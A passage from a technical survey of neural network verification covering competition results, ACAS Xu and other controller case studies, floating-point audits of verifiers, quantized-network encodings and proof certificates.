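The number of parameters in a network hardly predicts whether a verifier can prove its properties. PyRAT proved 15 of the 18 properties of VGG-16, a standard image classifier with 138 million parameters, but none of the 68 that hold for the drone controller, which has 275 parameters. The number of parameters mainly determines how long it takes to compute the bounds once. Some of the VGG-16 properties let only a single pixel change, so few neurons can switch. The drone properties cover whole ranges of positions and speeds, so even a tiny network can need many splits.

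A benchmark called ReluSplitter shows the importance of neurons that never switch. Its proposers take a network and rewrite it so that it computes the same function with more neurons that can switch. For example, a neuron whose input z always lies between 1 and 3 is always on and needs no case split. But z also equals

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z),

and both of these ReLUs switch at z = 2. The function and the property stay the same, but the verifier has more open neurons. Alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck still settled all 120 instances of this benchmark, while PyRAT settled 94.

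Training also affects how often a verifier times out. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers to be robust and ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 properties of each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. About 5 per cent of the 60,000 runs timed out. For one architecture, the rate was 6.6 per cent when pixel values could change by 2/255, but only 1.3 per cent for a version trained and tested with changes of 8/255. The second version was easier to verify despite the larger changes, presumably because training for them had made the network simpler to bound. That training also lowered accuracy from 84 to 57 per cent, which explains part of the difference in timeouts, because a misclassified image is already a counterexample. If such images never time out, the rates among correctly classified images are 7.9 and 2.3 per cent.

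Many of the refuted properties were easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradient, then tries to prove the property by bound propagation without splitting. On a machine without a GPU, it found 1,007 counterexamples, 85 per cent as many as alpha-beta-CROWN, but only 27 per cent as many proofs. Four tools also refuted all six instances for the network with the most inputs, 1.2 million, because the counterexamples were easy to find. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks.

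Even ordinary multilayer perceptrons can be too hard for the best tools. In the CORA benchmark, whose networks have seven hidden layers of 250 ReLUs, 28 of 180 instances remained unsolved. The limit was only 30 seconds, though, so some of them might be solved with an hour each. The ViT networks are harder for their size because they are small transformers, whose attention layers multiply computed values together and apply a softmax. A verifier has to relax all these operations, and the errors add up.

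Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, builds test cases from the NP-hardness proof for ReLU networks. It encodes 100 random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables as networks with one hidden layer of up to 700 ReLUs. Four tools settled all of them, with about 100 seconds per instance. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, found all 50 counterexamples but completed only one of the 50 proofs. SAT solvers also easily solve random formulas of this size, so instances built from a hardness proof need not be hard at moderate sizes.

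### SMT solvers among the entrants

No general-purpose SMT solver entered in 2025 or 2026. Z3 took part only as a component of SobolBox, which uses it to read the input ranges from the property file and to check the property against an output range. SobolBox estimates this range by sampling and local optimisation, so the true range may be wider. SobolBox's developer calls its "unsat" answers high-confidence but unsound. They still earn points if nobody finds a counterexample, and in 2026 SobolBox scored the full 100 points on two benchmarks this way.

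Among the leading tools, NeuralSAT is the most similar to an SMT solver, since it searches like one, but it uses bounds designed for networks. Marabou did not enter in either year, though its developers contributed a benchmark. The competition therefore doesn't directly measure how much worse Z3 or cvc5 perform than the leading tools. But the solvers in the electric-motor study all failed on a query about a network with 48 ReLUs, while the leading VNN-COMP tools solve most instances on networks with thousands of ReLUs in minutes. The networks and input regions differ, but those differences probably don't explain so large a gap.

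### What the results leave open

The share of unsolved instances depends heavily on how proposers select them. Verification of Kaulen's robust classifiers timed out on 5 per cent of test images, but he drew three of every ten benchmark instances from those timeouts, and alpha-beta-CROWN left 37 per cent of the benchmark unsolved. The proposers of the CIFAR-100 benchmark removed images that a simple bound calculation could prove robust, while the TLL properties are skewed towards violations. An engineer therefore can't use these percentages to estimate the chance of verifying a new network. The percentages also don't measure progress from year to year, because the benchmarks change. Ladner and colleagues list fixed benchmarks for measuring progress as an idea for future competitions.

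Participants also help choose the benchmarks. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of them vote for it, and the others go into a separately scored extended track. Participants also propose many of the benchmarks. The team behind alpha-beta-CROWN proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 in the 2026 regular track. This is not necessarily unfair, since Vibecheck did almost as well on most of those seven. However, problems that no current tool can read are unlikely to appear.

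Teams may also tune their tools to the benchmarks. NNV's developers, for instance, choose a different strategy for each one. An engineer with a new network has no settings tuned to it and may get worse results from the same tool. NeuralSAT's developers say it runs untuned, so its scores are a better guide to what that engineer can expect.

Most properties concern a small region around one input. The main exceptions involve networks with few inputs. The TLL networks have two inputs, and the 12 safety certificates for control systems in one benchmark, each of which must hold for every state, have two to six. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled all of these. The competition provides little evidence about bounding outputs over the whole domain of a network with dozens of inputs.

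Some of the claimed proofs may be false. ACT reported proofs of all 200 ViT properties, 77 more than alpha-beta-CROWN. The benchmark's proposers had removed images for which a strong search found a counterexample, so a false proof would be hard to detect. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, though it may have a better method for transformers. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check.

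Neither edition includes kernel models. Someone could enter a Gaussian support vector regressor in the network form that Liu and colleagues use for classifiers, but nobody has. VNN-COMP scores are therefore no evidence of how many support vectors a verifier can handle.

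## Case studies of aircraft, cart-pole and prosthetic-hand controllers

In a competition, a verifier receives a network and a property to check. Engineers verifying a particular controller must first decide what to prove and for which inputs. If the solver finds a counterexample, they must also decide whether the controller or the property is wrong.

### Collision avoidance with ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises horizontal turns. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too much for certified avionics hardware. They then trained 45 neural networks to replace the table, and these take up less than 3 megabytes. Katz and colleagues used an early prototype of these networks as the main test of Reluplex.

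The aircraft controller consists of 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the controller issues the advisory with the lowest score.

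Engineers had tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues instead wrote ten properties to prove, based on three expectations: the networks should not advise unnecessary turns, should give consistent advice within a region, and should not advise strong turns when there is plenty of time. The table shows seven of these properties. The "share of the domain" is calculated from the input ranges, with the ranges in property 7 as the full domain.

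| Property | Situation | Requirement | Share of the domain | Reluplex's result | Average time per settled network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | distant, much slower intruder | "clear" scores at most 1,500 | 1 in 5,000 | 41 proved, 4 timeouts | 2.7 hours |
| 2 | same as property 1 | "clear" never has the worst score | 1 in 5,000 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 38 minutes |
| 3 | intruder straight ahead and approaching | advice is not "clear" | 1 in 40 million | 42 proved | 11 minutes |
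| 5 | intruder near, approaching from the left | advice is "strong right" | 1 in 180 million | proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6 | intruder at least 12,000 feet away, not ahead | advice is "clear" | 1 in 2,000 | proved | 50 hours |
| 7 | any position, large vertical separation | no strong turn | all of it | timeout | – |
| 8 | large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | "clear" or "weak left" | 1 in 900 | refuted | 11 hours |

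Reluplex settled 166 of 171 queries across all ten properties, in about ten days of total computing time. The only property that covered the whole domain timed out. But region size doesn't explain all the differences, since property 5 has a smaller region than property 3 and took about 30 times as long. One reason may be that property 3 is violated only if "clear" scores better than all four turns at once, whereas property 5 is violated if any one of four other scores beats "strong right". The networks also differ.

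A robustness test on one of the networks shows the effect of region size more clearly. Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that the advice at one input point stays the same if each input changes by at most 0.01, and four hours to prove it for changes of up to 0.1.

Neither refutation revealed an unknown fault. The 35 violations of property 2 were acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8 was a real disagreement with the lookup table, but simulations had already shown it. Katz and colleagues write that retraining would address it.

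Writing a property also requires knowledge of the system. Katz and colleagues left three networks out of property 3 and the similar property 4. These networks apply when the previous advice was "clear" and the aircraft have at least 60 seconds before they lose vertical separation, so "clear" can be reasonable even with an intruder straight ahead. *NNV* (2020) includes results for all 45 networks, and on both properties three networks, presumably the same three, differ from the other 42. The competition also uses all 45, so some of the violations it counts may be sensible advice.

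### The same properties from 2017 to 2026

Later researchers kept using these networks and properties, making them the field's longest-running measure of progress. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) introduced ReluVal, which settled the queries on which Reluplex had timed out. On an additional property, Reluplex had not finished after 48 hours, while ReluVal needed less than five minutes. *NNV* gives times for both tools on four processor cores. Reluplex took 28,454 seconds on property 3 and 11,880 seconds on property 4, while ReluVal took 416 and 27 seconds. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) later introduced Neurify and reported that it was on average 20 times faster than ReluVal.

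By 2026, three tools could settle every query in the competition version. Ladner and colleagues report that alpha-beta-CROWN proved each of the first ten queries in 1.5 to 2.4 seconds. These queries appear to be property 1 on ten of the networks, and Reluplex took roughly 5,000 times as long on average for that property. Part of the speedup comes from alpha-beta-CROWN's use of a GPU.

These times are for answers that no separate program has checked. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) measured how long it takes to check the proofs that Marabou produces for these networks. Checking took 302,021 seconds in total, or about 84 hours. Shortening the proofs first reduced this by more than 80 per cent, to around 15 hours.

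ACAS Xu suits input splitting because it has only five inputs. Halving all five input ranges gives 32 smaller boxes, and the bounds on each box are tighter. Doing the same for an image with 784 pixels would give about 10²³⁶ boxes. PyRAT, like Marabou, splits the inputs only on smaller problems, according to its developers' entry in Kaulen and colleagues' report. Much of the speedup on ACAS Xu may therefore not carry over to networks with many inputs.

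Katz and colleagues also tried to prove global robustness, which requires similar outputs for every pair of nearby inputs in the domain, but they succeeded only on small networks. The formula contains two copies of the network, which for ACAS Xu would mean 600 ReLUs and ten input variables.

Each of the ten properties concerns a single piece of advice, so none of them guarantees that the aircraft will avoid a collision. That depends on the sequence of advice and on how the aircraft move in between. Verifying it requires a formula that includes the physics of their motion.

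### A cart-pole controller over several time steps

In *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2015), Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues tried to verify a neural network controller for the cart-pole system, a standard exercise in control theory in which a cart moving along a rail must keep a pole balanced on top. The state s consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. Every 20 milliseconds, a sigmoid network N with two hidden layers reads s and chooses a force F, and the physics P then determines the next state.

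They used *bounded model checking*, which writes out a fixed number of time steps k in one formula:

s₀ lies in the starting range

Fₜ = N(sₜ) and sₜ₊₁ = P(sₜ, Fₜ), for t = 0, …, k − 1

sₖ is in the forbidden set.

If the formula has no solution, the controller cannot reach the forbidden set in exactly k steps. Each step adds a copy of the network and a copy of the physics to the formula. The physics is the larger burden because the equations of motion contain sines and cosines, and the simulator divides each step into ten smaller ones and computes the accelerations four times in each. A single step needs more than 400 constraints.

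The solver was iSAT3, a successor of the HySAT solver that Pulina and Tacchella used for their robot arm. It stores an interval for each variable and narrows it using the constraints. Scheibler and colleagues found that this works badly on hundreds of small, linked constraints. The solver often updates a variable before its inputs are final, then has to update it again. It also ignores very small improvements, which could otherwise continue endlessly, so the intervals stay wider than necessary.

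They therefore added five functions to the solver, one for the network and one for each component of the next state. Each function computes its result in the right order, and the solver works with only five quantities per time step. They tested both versions with limits of 15 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory. The simple property concerns the states the system can reach from a given starting range, and checking it mostly requires calculating forwards. The harder property concerns whether the system can reach certain states, and checking it also requires reasoning backwards from the outputs to the inputs.

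| Steps | Time covered | Simple, plain formula | Simple, added functions | Harder, plain formula | Harder, added functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 s | 2.1 s | 0.3 s | 6.1 s | 0.4 s |
| 2 | 0.04 s | 95 s | 0.4 s | 78 s | 0.5 s |
| 3 | 0.06 s | 660 s | 0.4 s | timeout | 1.0 s |
| 5 | 0.1 s | timeout | 0.5 s | timeout | 3.8 s |
| 10 | 0.2 s | out of memory | 0.7 s | timeout | 1.7 s |
| 500 | 10 s | out of memory | 75 s | not tested | not tested |

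The plain formula therefore covered at most 0.06 seconds of balancing. The added functions extended this to ten seconds for the simple property, but only with 1,024-bit numbers, because rounding errors grow from step to step. Extra digits can't compensate for a wide starting range, whose width may grow in the same way, so the 500-step result doesn't show how many different starting positions the method could cover. Scheibler and colleagues concluded that they could handle only rather small numbers of steps and very basic safety properties.

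### One step instead of many

A proof for ten seconds also leaves open what happens in the eleventh. Scheibler and colleagues suggested methods based on Lyapunov's stability theory as an alternative, and current control benchmarks use this kind of approach. One looks for a set of safe states that the system can never leave, and describes it by a function V that is at most 0 inside the set. The verifier then has to prove two statements:

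1. Every state with V(s) ≤ 0 meets the safety requirement.
2. If V(s) ≤ 0, then V is also at most 0 at the next state.

By induction, a system that starts in the set remains safe forever. For instance, if the next state is always half the current one, the interval from −1 to 1 is such a set, because one step takes it to the interval from −0.5 to 0.5. The formula contains only one copy of the controller and the physics, however long the system runs. The difficulty is then finding V, which is usually another neural network.

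The 12 safety certificates in the 2026 competition's cersyve benchmark are queries of this kind. Three tools proved six and refuted the other six. Cersyve includes two versions of V for each task, one after initial training and one after further tuning, so a refutation may only mean that V needs more training, and the controller could still be safe.

The competition's drone benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, uses a Lyapunov function V, which must decrease over time. To avoid sines and cosines, the benchmark's proposers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. Two tools settled all of the benchmark's queries. Tools have become much faster since 2015, but easier formulas also explain much of these results, so the results don't show how many cart-pole steps a current tool could unroll.

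### A prosthetic hand that drops objects

A learned model can control a prosthetic hand by translating electrical signals from the user's forearm muscles into movement. In *Improving Reliability of Myocontrol Using Formal Verification*, Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2019) addressed the problem that the predicted grip can weaken when the user squeezes harder than in training, so the hand may drop what it holds. During training, the user rests, makes a fist and bends the wrist each way, always with moderate force. Recording more data at high force would strain the user's muscles.

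The model is a weighted sum of cosines with random frequencies, which approximates a regression model with a Gaussian kernel. Its number of terms is fixed in advance, so its formula does not grow with the training set as that of a support vector regressor does. There are eight muscle sensors, but the property needs only one variable. Let R be the average signal at rest and A the average signal for an action such as a fist. The points R + t(A − R) then stand for the same action at increasing force, with t = 1 as the force used in training. The property is

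for every t ≥ 1, f(R + t(A − R)) ≥ 1,

where 1 is full activation. The formula for the solver is "t ≥ 1 and f < 1". Guidotti and colleagues used dReal, which accepts cosines and allows a small numerical tolerance. Whenever it found a violation, they generated artificial training data around that point, labelled it with a suitably high activation and retrained the model. They repeated this until dReal found no more violations.

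The property cannot hold without an upper limit on t, because a finite sum of cosines keeps returning close to its earlier values, including its near-zero value at rest. In practice, the sensors' maximum signal provides a limit.

In the trials, 18 people without a disability controlled a virtual hand on a screen. In the first experiment, with six participants, the repaired model made no significant difference to the success rate. In the second, Guidotti and colleagues reduced the model's output by a quarter, so that the other twelve participants had to use more force than in training. The success rate was 14.6 per cent with the original model and 46.5 per cent with the repaired one.

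A simpler repair worked almost as well. It checked values of t at intervals of 0.001 instead of calling a solver, and its success rate was 45.8 per cent. If each participant's 36 tasks were divided equally among the three systems, the two repaired models differed by one success in 144 attempts. The repair took 17 seconds with the solver and 14 without it. One would expect a grid to work well with a single variable, because a smooth function changes little over a distance of 0.001. With all eight signals free, a grid with 1,000 values for each would need 10²⁴ points, so a solver would have a clearer advantage if it could finish. Guidotti and colleagues expect the solver's running time to increase dramatically on harder problems.

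### Choosing inputs and changing designs

In all these systems, the engineers could describe the relevant inputs with few variables: five for the aircraft, four for the cart and one for each action of the hand. A controller that uses a camera has thousands of inputs, and most combinations of pixel values don't look like any real scene. Another competition benchmark avoids this problem for a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera, by placing an image generator in front of the controller. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 queries, but the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce.

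Counterexamples changed these designs more than proofs did. For the prosthetic hand and the earlier robot arm, counterexamples supplied new training data, and the retrained models satisfied properties that the originals had violated. For ACAS Xu, a counterexample confirmed a fault that engineers already planned to correct. The cart-pole study did not lead to a new controller.

The benefit for users is also uncertain. Only the hand study tested people, and its results are stronger evidence for repairing the model than for using an SMT solver to do so. None of its participants were amputees, and a prosthetic hand in everyday use must also work despite fatigue, shifting sensors and the weight of objects.

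Nine years of results on ACAS Xu do not show how solving time grows with network size, because all 45 networks have the same number of ReLUs and inputs.

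## Audits: whether the proof covers the program that runs

The case studies mostly verified models that use exact real arithmetic. The program on the aircraft or in the prosthetic hand rounds after almost every operation, so it computes a slightly different function. Verifiers also have rounding errors and bugs, so several groups have audited them by searching for inputs that violate a property reported as proved.

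### Rounding and the order of addition

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1, 0.004 and 0.004. Working from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00, and the second addition gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and then rounds 1.008 to 1.01.

If a neuron subtracts 1 from this sum and applies a ReLU, the exact output is 0.008, but the first program outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.01. A verifier that uses exact fractions would correctly prove that the real-valued output is above 0 and below 0.009, but the first program violates the lower limit and the second violates the upper one.

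Floating-point numbers with 32 bits hold about seven significant digits, so their errors are much smaller. But a network can perform millions of operations, and software libraries arrange them to run as fast as possible. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, ran the same network with five implementations of its convolutional layers available in the machine-learning library PyTorch. The outputs usually differed slightly after the first layer. Changing one pixel by less than a millionth made the final scores jump irregularly, even though no ReLU changed state.

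An SMT solver can in principle model floating-point arithmetic exactly, but Henzinger and colleagues describe methods that do this as extremely inefficient, which is why most research uses real numbers. An exact formula would also have to specify the order of every addition, so the proof would cover only one implementation and might not hold after a change of library or processor.

### False proofs from rounding

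Jia and Rinard audited MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. They trained one small network on handwritten digits and one on colour photographs, and took 32 images for each that MIPVerify had declared robust. They then darkened each image until MIPVerify only just declared it robust, and searched the permitted box around it for an image that the running program misclassified. With two networks and five implementations, this gave 320 cases. The search succeeded in 82 of them:

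| Implementation of the convolutional layers | Digits, of 32 | Photographs, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default method | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd method produced by far the most false proofs. It rearranges a convolution so that it runs faster, but with larger rounding errors.

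Jia and Rinard deliberately moved every image to the edge of what MIPVerify would accept, so these counts are not error rates for ordinary images. The 238 failed searches are not evidence of safety, because many failed when MIPVerify timed out before it had located the edge precisely. All 35 searches that started from an image with a score margin below 0.00000083 succeeded, and in 18 of them the program already misclassified the starting image.

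The audit does not separate rounding in the verifier from rounding in the network. A complete verifier's guarantee assumes exact arithmetic. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) used the verifier's rounding errors to construct networks whose actual robustness differs from what the verifier computes.

A verifier can guard against errors in its own calculations by rounding its bounds outwards, as SAVer does. Its result is then true of the real-valued network but may still be false of the deployed one. In the three-digit example, the first program would not output 0.008 however carefully the verifier calculated. Someone who wanted to hide bad behaviour could build a network that exploits such a difference, behaving as proved on most machines but giving different answers on one.

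The organisers of the verification competition had a related problem when checking counterexamples. Earlier editions allowed small violations of the constraints, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. For the two-neuron network, whose output never exceeds 1, one tool could prove y ≤ 1 while another returned an input with y = 1 as a counterexample and passed the loosened check. Ladner and colleagues report that since 2026 the input must meet its constraints exactly, and a fixed version of the program ONNX Runtime computes the output on a CPU. They acknowledge that this makes borderline verdicts reproducible, but the verdicts still depend on the implementation.

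### Planted counterexamples

The competition accepts any claimed proof that no tool refutes, so a false one can go unnoticed. On a benchmark of image transformers in the 2023 edition, Marabou reported a proof of every property for which no entrant had found a counterexample. The organisers later traced these claimed proofs to problems with an external solver.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built test cases with known answers for *SoundnessBench*. For each network, they chose ten points and a counterexample near each one. They then trained the network to misclassify these counterexamples but resist attacks everywhere else around the points. They kept only the counterexamples that strong automated attacks had failed to find, which left 206 across 26 networks. The networks included multilayer perceptrons, convolutional networks and small transformers. They also mixed in ordinary points so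 that a developer could not assume that every property was false.

Any claimed proof for one of the 206 properties is a bug. With a limit of 100 seconds per property, the percentages that Zhou and colleagues report correspond to these counts:

| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 | average pooling |
| alpha-beta-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 | average pooling |
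| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 | average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | tanh, transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | – |
| PyRAT | 0 | – |

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou could not read the transformers, so they faced only 186 of the properties.

An average pooling layer slides a window over the image and averages the pixels inside it. Alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT made errors on these layers because of a bug, not rounding. Both use the same library to compute bounds, and it treated every window as moving by its own width. When a window moved by a different amount, the library computed bounds for the wrong layer without warning. The library's developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. Marabou's developers suspect that its errors come from its interaction with the Gurobi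 solver, but nobody has established the cause.

Because the two tools shared a library, their agreement did little to confirm the result. A competition that treats a property as proved when several tools agree risks the same problem.

No tool gave a false proof for the multilayer perceptrons, which contained 31 of the planted counterexamples. This is only mildly reassuring, because the tools also found few of these counterexamples, and a run that times out cannot produce a false proof. Developers have also tested ReLU perceptrons longer than any other type of network.

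Some tools now include their own checks. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and compares the resulting values with the bounds it computed. If the bounds place a neuron between 0 and 0.5 and a run produces 0.7, the bounds are wrong. This check takes little computation and would probably catch a badly modelled pooling layer, but it can miss an error that affects only rare inputs.

### Exact proofs for quantized networks

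The order of addition doesn't change the output of a network that calculates with integers, because integer addition is exact as long as the computer reserves enough bits for the sum.

Jia and Rinard point out that floating-point hardware can be just as exact if values lie on a coarse grid. If every activation and weight is a multiple of 1/16, each product is a multiple of 1/256, and so is the exact sum. If the rounding error is below 1/512, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of 1/256 recovers the exact value.

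Real-valued proofs do not carry over to quantized networks, because quantization deliberately rounds much more coarsely. Consider a neuron with two inputs between 0 and 15. It computes

s = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1,

divides s by 4, rounds down, and clips the result to the range from 0 to 15. If x₁ is at least 5 and x₂ is at most 3, then s is at least 10, so without rounding the output is at least 2.5. The quantized neuron outputs 2 at (5, 3), which refutes the property "y ≥ 2.5".

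The SMT theory of bit-vectors describes this arithmetic exactly. Each variable has a fixed number of bits, and the theory includes addition, multiplication and shifts. The following formula asks whether the neuron can exceed 11:

```
(set-logic QF_BV)
(declare-const x1 (_ BitVec 7))
(declare-const x2 (_ BitVec 7))
(assert (bvule x1 (_ bv15 7)))
(assert (bvule x2 (_ bv15 7)))
(define-fun s () (_ BitVec 7)
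  (bvadd (bvsub (bvmul (_ bv3 7) x1)
                (bvmul (_ bv2 7) x2))
         (_ bv1 7)))
(define-fun r () (_ BitVec 7) (bvashr s (_ bv2 7)))
(define-fun y () (_ BitVec 7)
  (ite (bvslt r (_ bv0 7)) (_ bv0 7) r))
(assert (bvugt y (_ bv11 7)))
(check-sat)
```

Here `(_ bv3 7)` is the number 3 in seven bits, and `bvashr` shifts s two places to the right, which divides it by 4 and rounds down. The largest s is 46, which the shift turns into 11, so the answer is "unsat". The neuron reaches 11.5 over the real numbers, so the same property would be false there.

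Solvers typically handle such formulas by "bit-blasting": they replace each bit with a true/false variable and each operation with a logical circuit, then call a SAT solver. Multiplications produce large circuits. Henzinger and colleagues tried to shrink the formulas with three simplifications, all of which apply to this neuron:

1. Interval arithmetic shows that s lies between −29 and 46, so the value after division lies between −8 and 11. It never reaches the upper clipping limit of 15, and the encoder can leave out that branch. The formula above already does so.
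2. A general rule would reserve ten bits for a sum of two products of 4-bit numbers. The range of s requires only seven.
3. If another neuron multiplies x₁ by 6, the encoder can reuse 3x₁ and shift it one place to the left instead of adding a second multiplication.

They tested the method on a 6-bit digit classifier with 96 hidden neurons and 52,650 parameters. Each pixel could change by up to ε steps. The SMT solver was Boolector, which they combined with either of two SAT solvers, Lingeling and CaDiCaL. The table gives the percentage of properties that each combination settled:

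| ε | Plain formula, Lingeling | Plain formula, CaDiCaL | Simplified formula, CaDiCaL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.6 | 92.9 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 20.2 | 94.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.1 | 74.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.0 | 55.7 |

With CaDiCaL, the simplifications reduced the median time from 2,798 to 5 seconds. This understates the gain, because the medians include only settled queries and the plain formula settled few of the hard ones. But the headline speed-up of three orders of magnitude compares the new method with Lingeling, so it includes the benefit of a better SAT solver. On a harder set of clothing images, the simplified formula settled 87.4 per cent of the queries at ε = 1 and 40.9 per cent at ε = 4.

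Almost all of the gain came from removing branches. Henzinger and colleagues repeated the digit experiment with one simplification switched off at a time. With all three, the solver settled 318 of 391 queries. It settled 315 without the narrower variables and 316 without the reuse of multiplications, but only 88 without the removal of branches, fewer than the 115 it settled with the plain formula. The researchers suspect that the other two simplifications tie variables together and so hinder Boolector's quick local search. As with real-valued networks, bounds that fix a neuron's behaviour in advance matter more than a compact formula.

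Verifying a network's exact quantized arithmetic still limits how large the network can be. Tjeng and colleagues verified a real-valued digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, about 50 times as many as the quantized network has, in a few seconds per image. The two studies used different input regions and training methods, so the ratio is only a rough guide. The number of bits also affects running time. In an earlier bit-vector encoding, dropping the last bit of every variable halved the running time on average. If the same rate applied here, an 8-bit version of the network would take about four times as long as the 6-bit one.

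Networks with 1-bit weights and activations translate directly into SAT formulas, and solvers have handled some of decent size, but engineers rarely deploy them.

### Certificates for "unsatisfiable"

The verifier has to record why each case is impossible so that an answer of "unsatisfiable" can be checked. The multipliers described earlier show this for a single case. For a whole ReLU network, the record can be a tree of case splits with a list of these multipliers at the end of each branch.

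For the property y ≤ 1.2 of the two-neuron network, the tree has three final cases. Each row of the table combines valid inequalities into an upper limit on y:

| Case | Expression for y or its upper bound | Inequalities and multipliers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ off | y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 | ½ times x₁ ≤ 1, ½ times x₂ ≤ 1 | y ≤ 1 |
| h₁ on, h₂ off | y = x₁ − x₂ | 1 times x₁ ≤ 1, 1 times x₂ ≥ 0 | y ≤ 1 |
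| h₁ on, h₂ on | y = 2x₁ − 1 | 2 times x₁ ≤ 1 | y ≤ 1 |

A checker first confirms that the splits cover every case. It then recomputes each combination with exact fractions and compares the result with 1.2. It must also confirm that the second neuron's input lies between −1 and 1, because the first row relies on those bounds. In a larger network, the verifier keeps tightening such bounds during the search, and each tighter bound needs its own justification.

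The multipliers need not be exact, because imprecise ones can weaken a bound slightly but cannot make it false. If the verifier records 0.499 instead of ½ in the first row, the checker is left with 0.001x₁ and 0.001x₂. Since both inputs are at most 1, these terms add at most 0.002, and the proof still works.

A certificate can be very large. Reluplex needed 570 splits on average for one property of the aircraft networks, which gives a tree with 571 final cases. Each case can require up to 1,200 multipliers (about four constraints for each of 300 neurons), so one proof could contain nearly 700,000 numbers. Many would be zero, but the improved bounds add more numbers. This helps explain why checking Marabou's proofs for these networks took days.

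Zhou and colleagues note that each proof-producing method works only with a particular verifier, so it can't be used to test most other tools. More tools are gaining the ability to produce proofs. Ladner and colleagues cite work on proof generation from both the Marabou and the NeuralSAT developers.

A certificate would expose a false claim caused by a faulty external solver, because the multipliers would not add up to a contradiction. It would not expose the pooling error if the checker accepted the verifier's own description of the layer, because the checker would then confirm a correct proof about the wrong network. The checker has to derive the constraints from the network file itself. Even then, the certificate concerns exact arithmetic and does not account for the order in which a GPU adds.

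### Whether a safety margin is enough

Errors in the seventh digit are probably too small to matter for most inputs, since few images lie within a millionth of the point where a proof stops holding. Jia and Rinard's results offer some support for this. The bound-propagation method CROWN verified 29 of their 32 original digit images but none of the 32 darkened ones. Its bounds were loose enough to reject every borderline case that MIPVerify had accepted.

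That protection disappears when the network comes from someone with a reason to deceive. Jia and Rinard also constructed a network that CROWN reported as robust, even though all five implementations misclassified a permitted input. The difference between the scores was tiny, but a later layer can multiply it by any constant, so no fixed threshold separates rounding errors from real differences.

They also reject proving robustness for pixel changes of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999. Shrinking the box helps only if the scores improve noticeably over that distance, and a ReLU network's scores can be constant there. If the verifier's answer is unsound, a small margin may not make up for the error.

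A margin gives a guarantee if it comes from a proved limit on the rounding error. Rounding to 32 bits changes a result by at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸ of its size. For a sum of n products, the total error is at most about n × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of their absolute values, in any order of addition. With 100 products no larger than 1, that is 0.0006. If the absolute weights into each later neuron add up to 10, two more layers can enlarge this error to 0.06, and they also add new rounding errors. If the total error is at most 0.07, a sound proof that the real-valued output stays below 1.13 guarantees that the program's output stays below 1.2.

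Actual errors are usually far smaller because many of them cancel, so the guaranteed margin can be larger than necessary. The margin also depends on the method of calculation. The Winograd method, for example, does not compute these products one by one, so it needs a different margin. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend that developers of sound verifiers state which implementations their proofs cover. In Kaulen and colleagues' report, PyRAT's developers say that its bounds remain valid under floating-point arithmetic.

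Support vector regressors can need an especially large margin because they subtract one large sum from another. In the earlier example, with 3,200 support vectors, weights of 1 or −1 and kernel values around 0.445, the absolute values of the terms add up to about 1,424. The guaranteed limit on the error in 32-bit arithmetic is therefore about 0.27, while the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1. This limit excludes any error in computing the exponentials. In 64-bit arithmetic it falls to less than a billionth. Adding the terms in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on, reduces the 32-bit limit to about 0.001, but the proof then covers only programs that add in this way.

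## Experiments that change the model instead of the solver

An engineer who can retrain or simplify a model before deploying it can choose one that is easy to verify, usually with some loss of accuracy. The proof then applies to the new model, so an engineer who verifies a simplified model but deploys the original must also show that the proof carries over.

Simply clipping the output can enforce a bound on it. A program that outputs min(y, 1.2) instead of y never exceeds 1.2, and proving this takes no solver. Clipping would also have kept the robot arm's predictions within 0.35 metres, but it would not have revealed the large prediction error that NeVer's search found. Local robustness requires changes to the model itself.

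### Pruning

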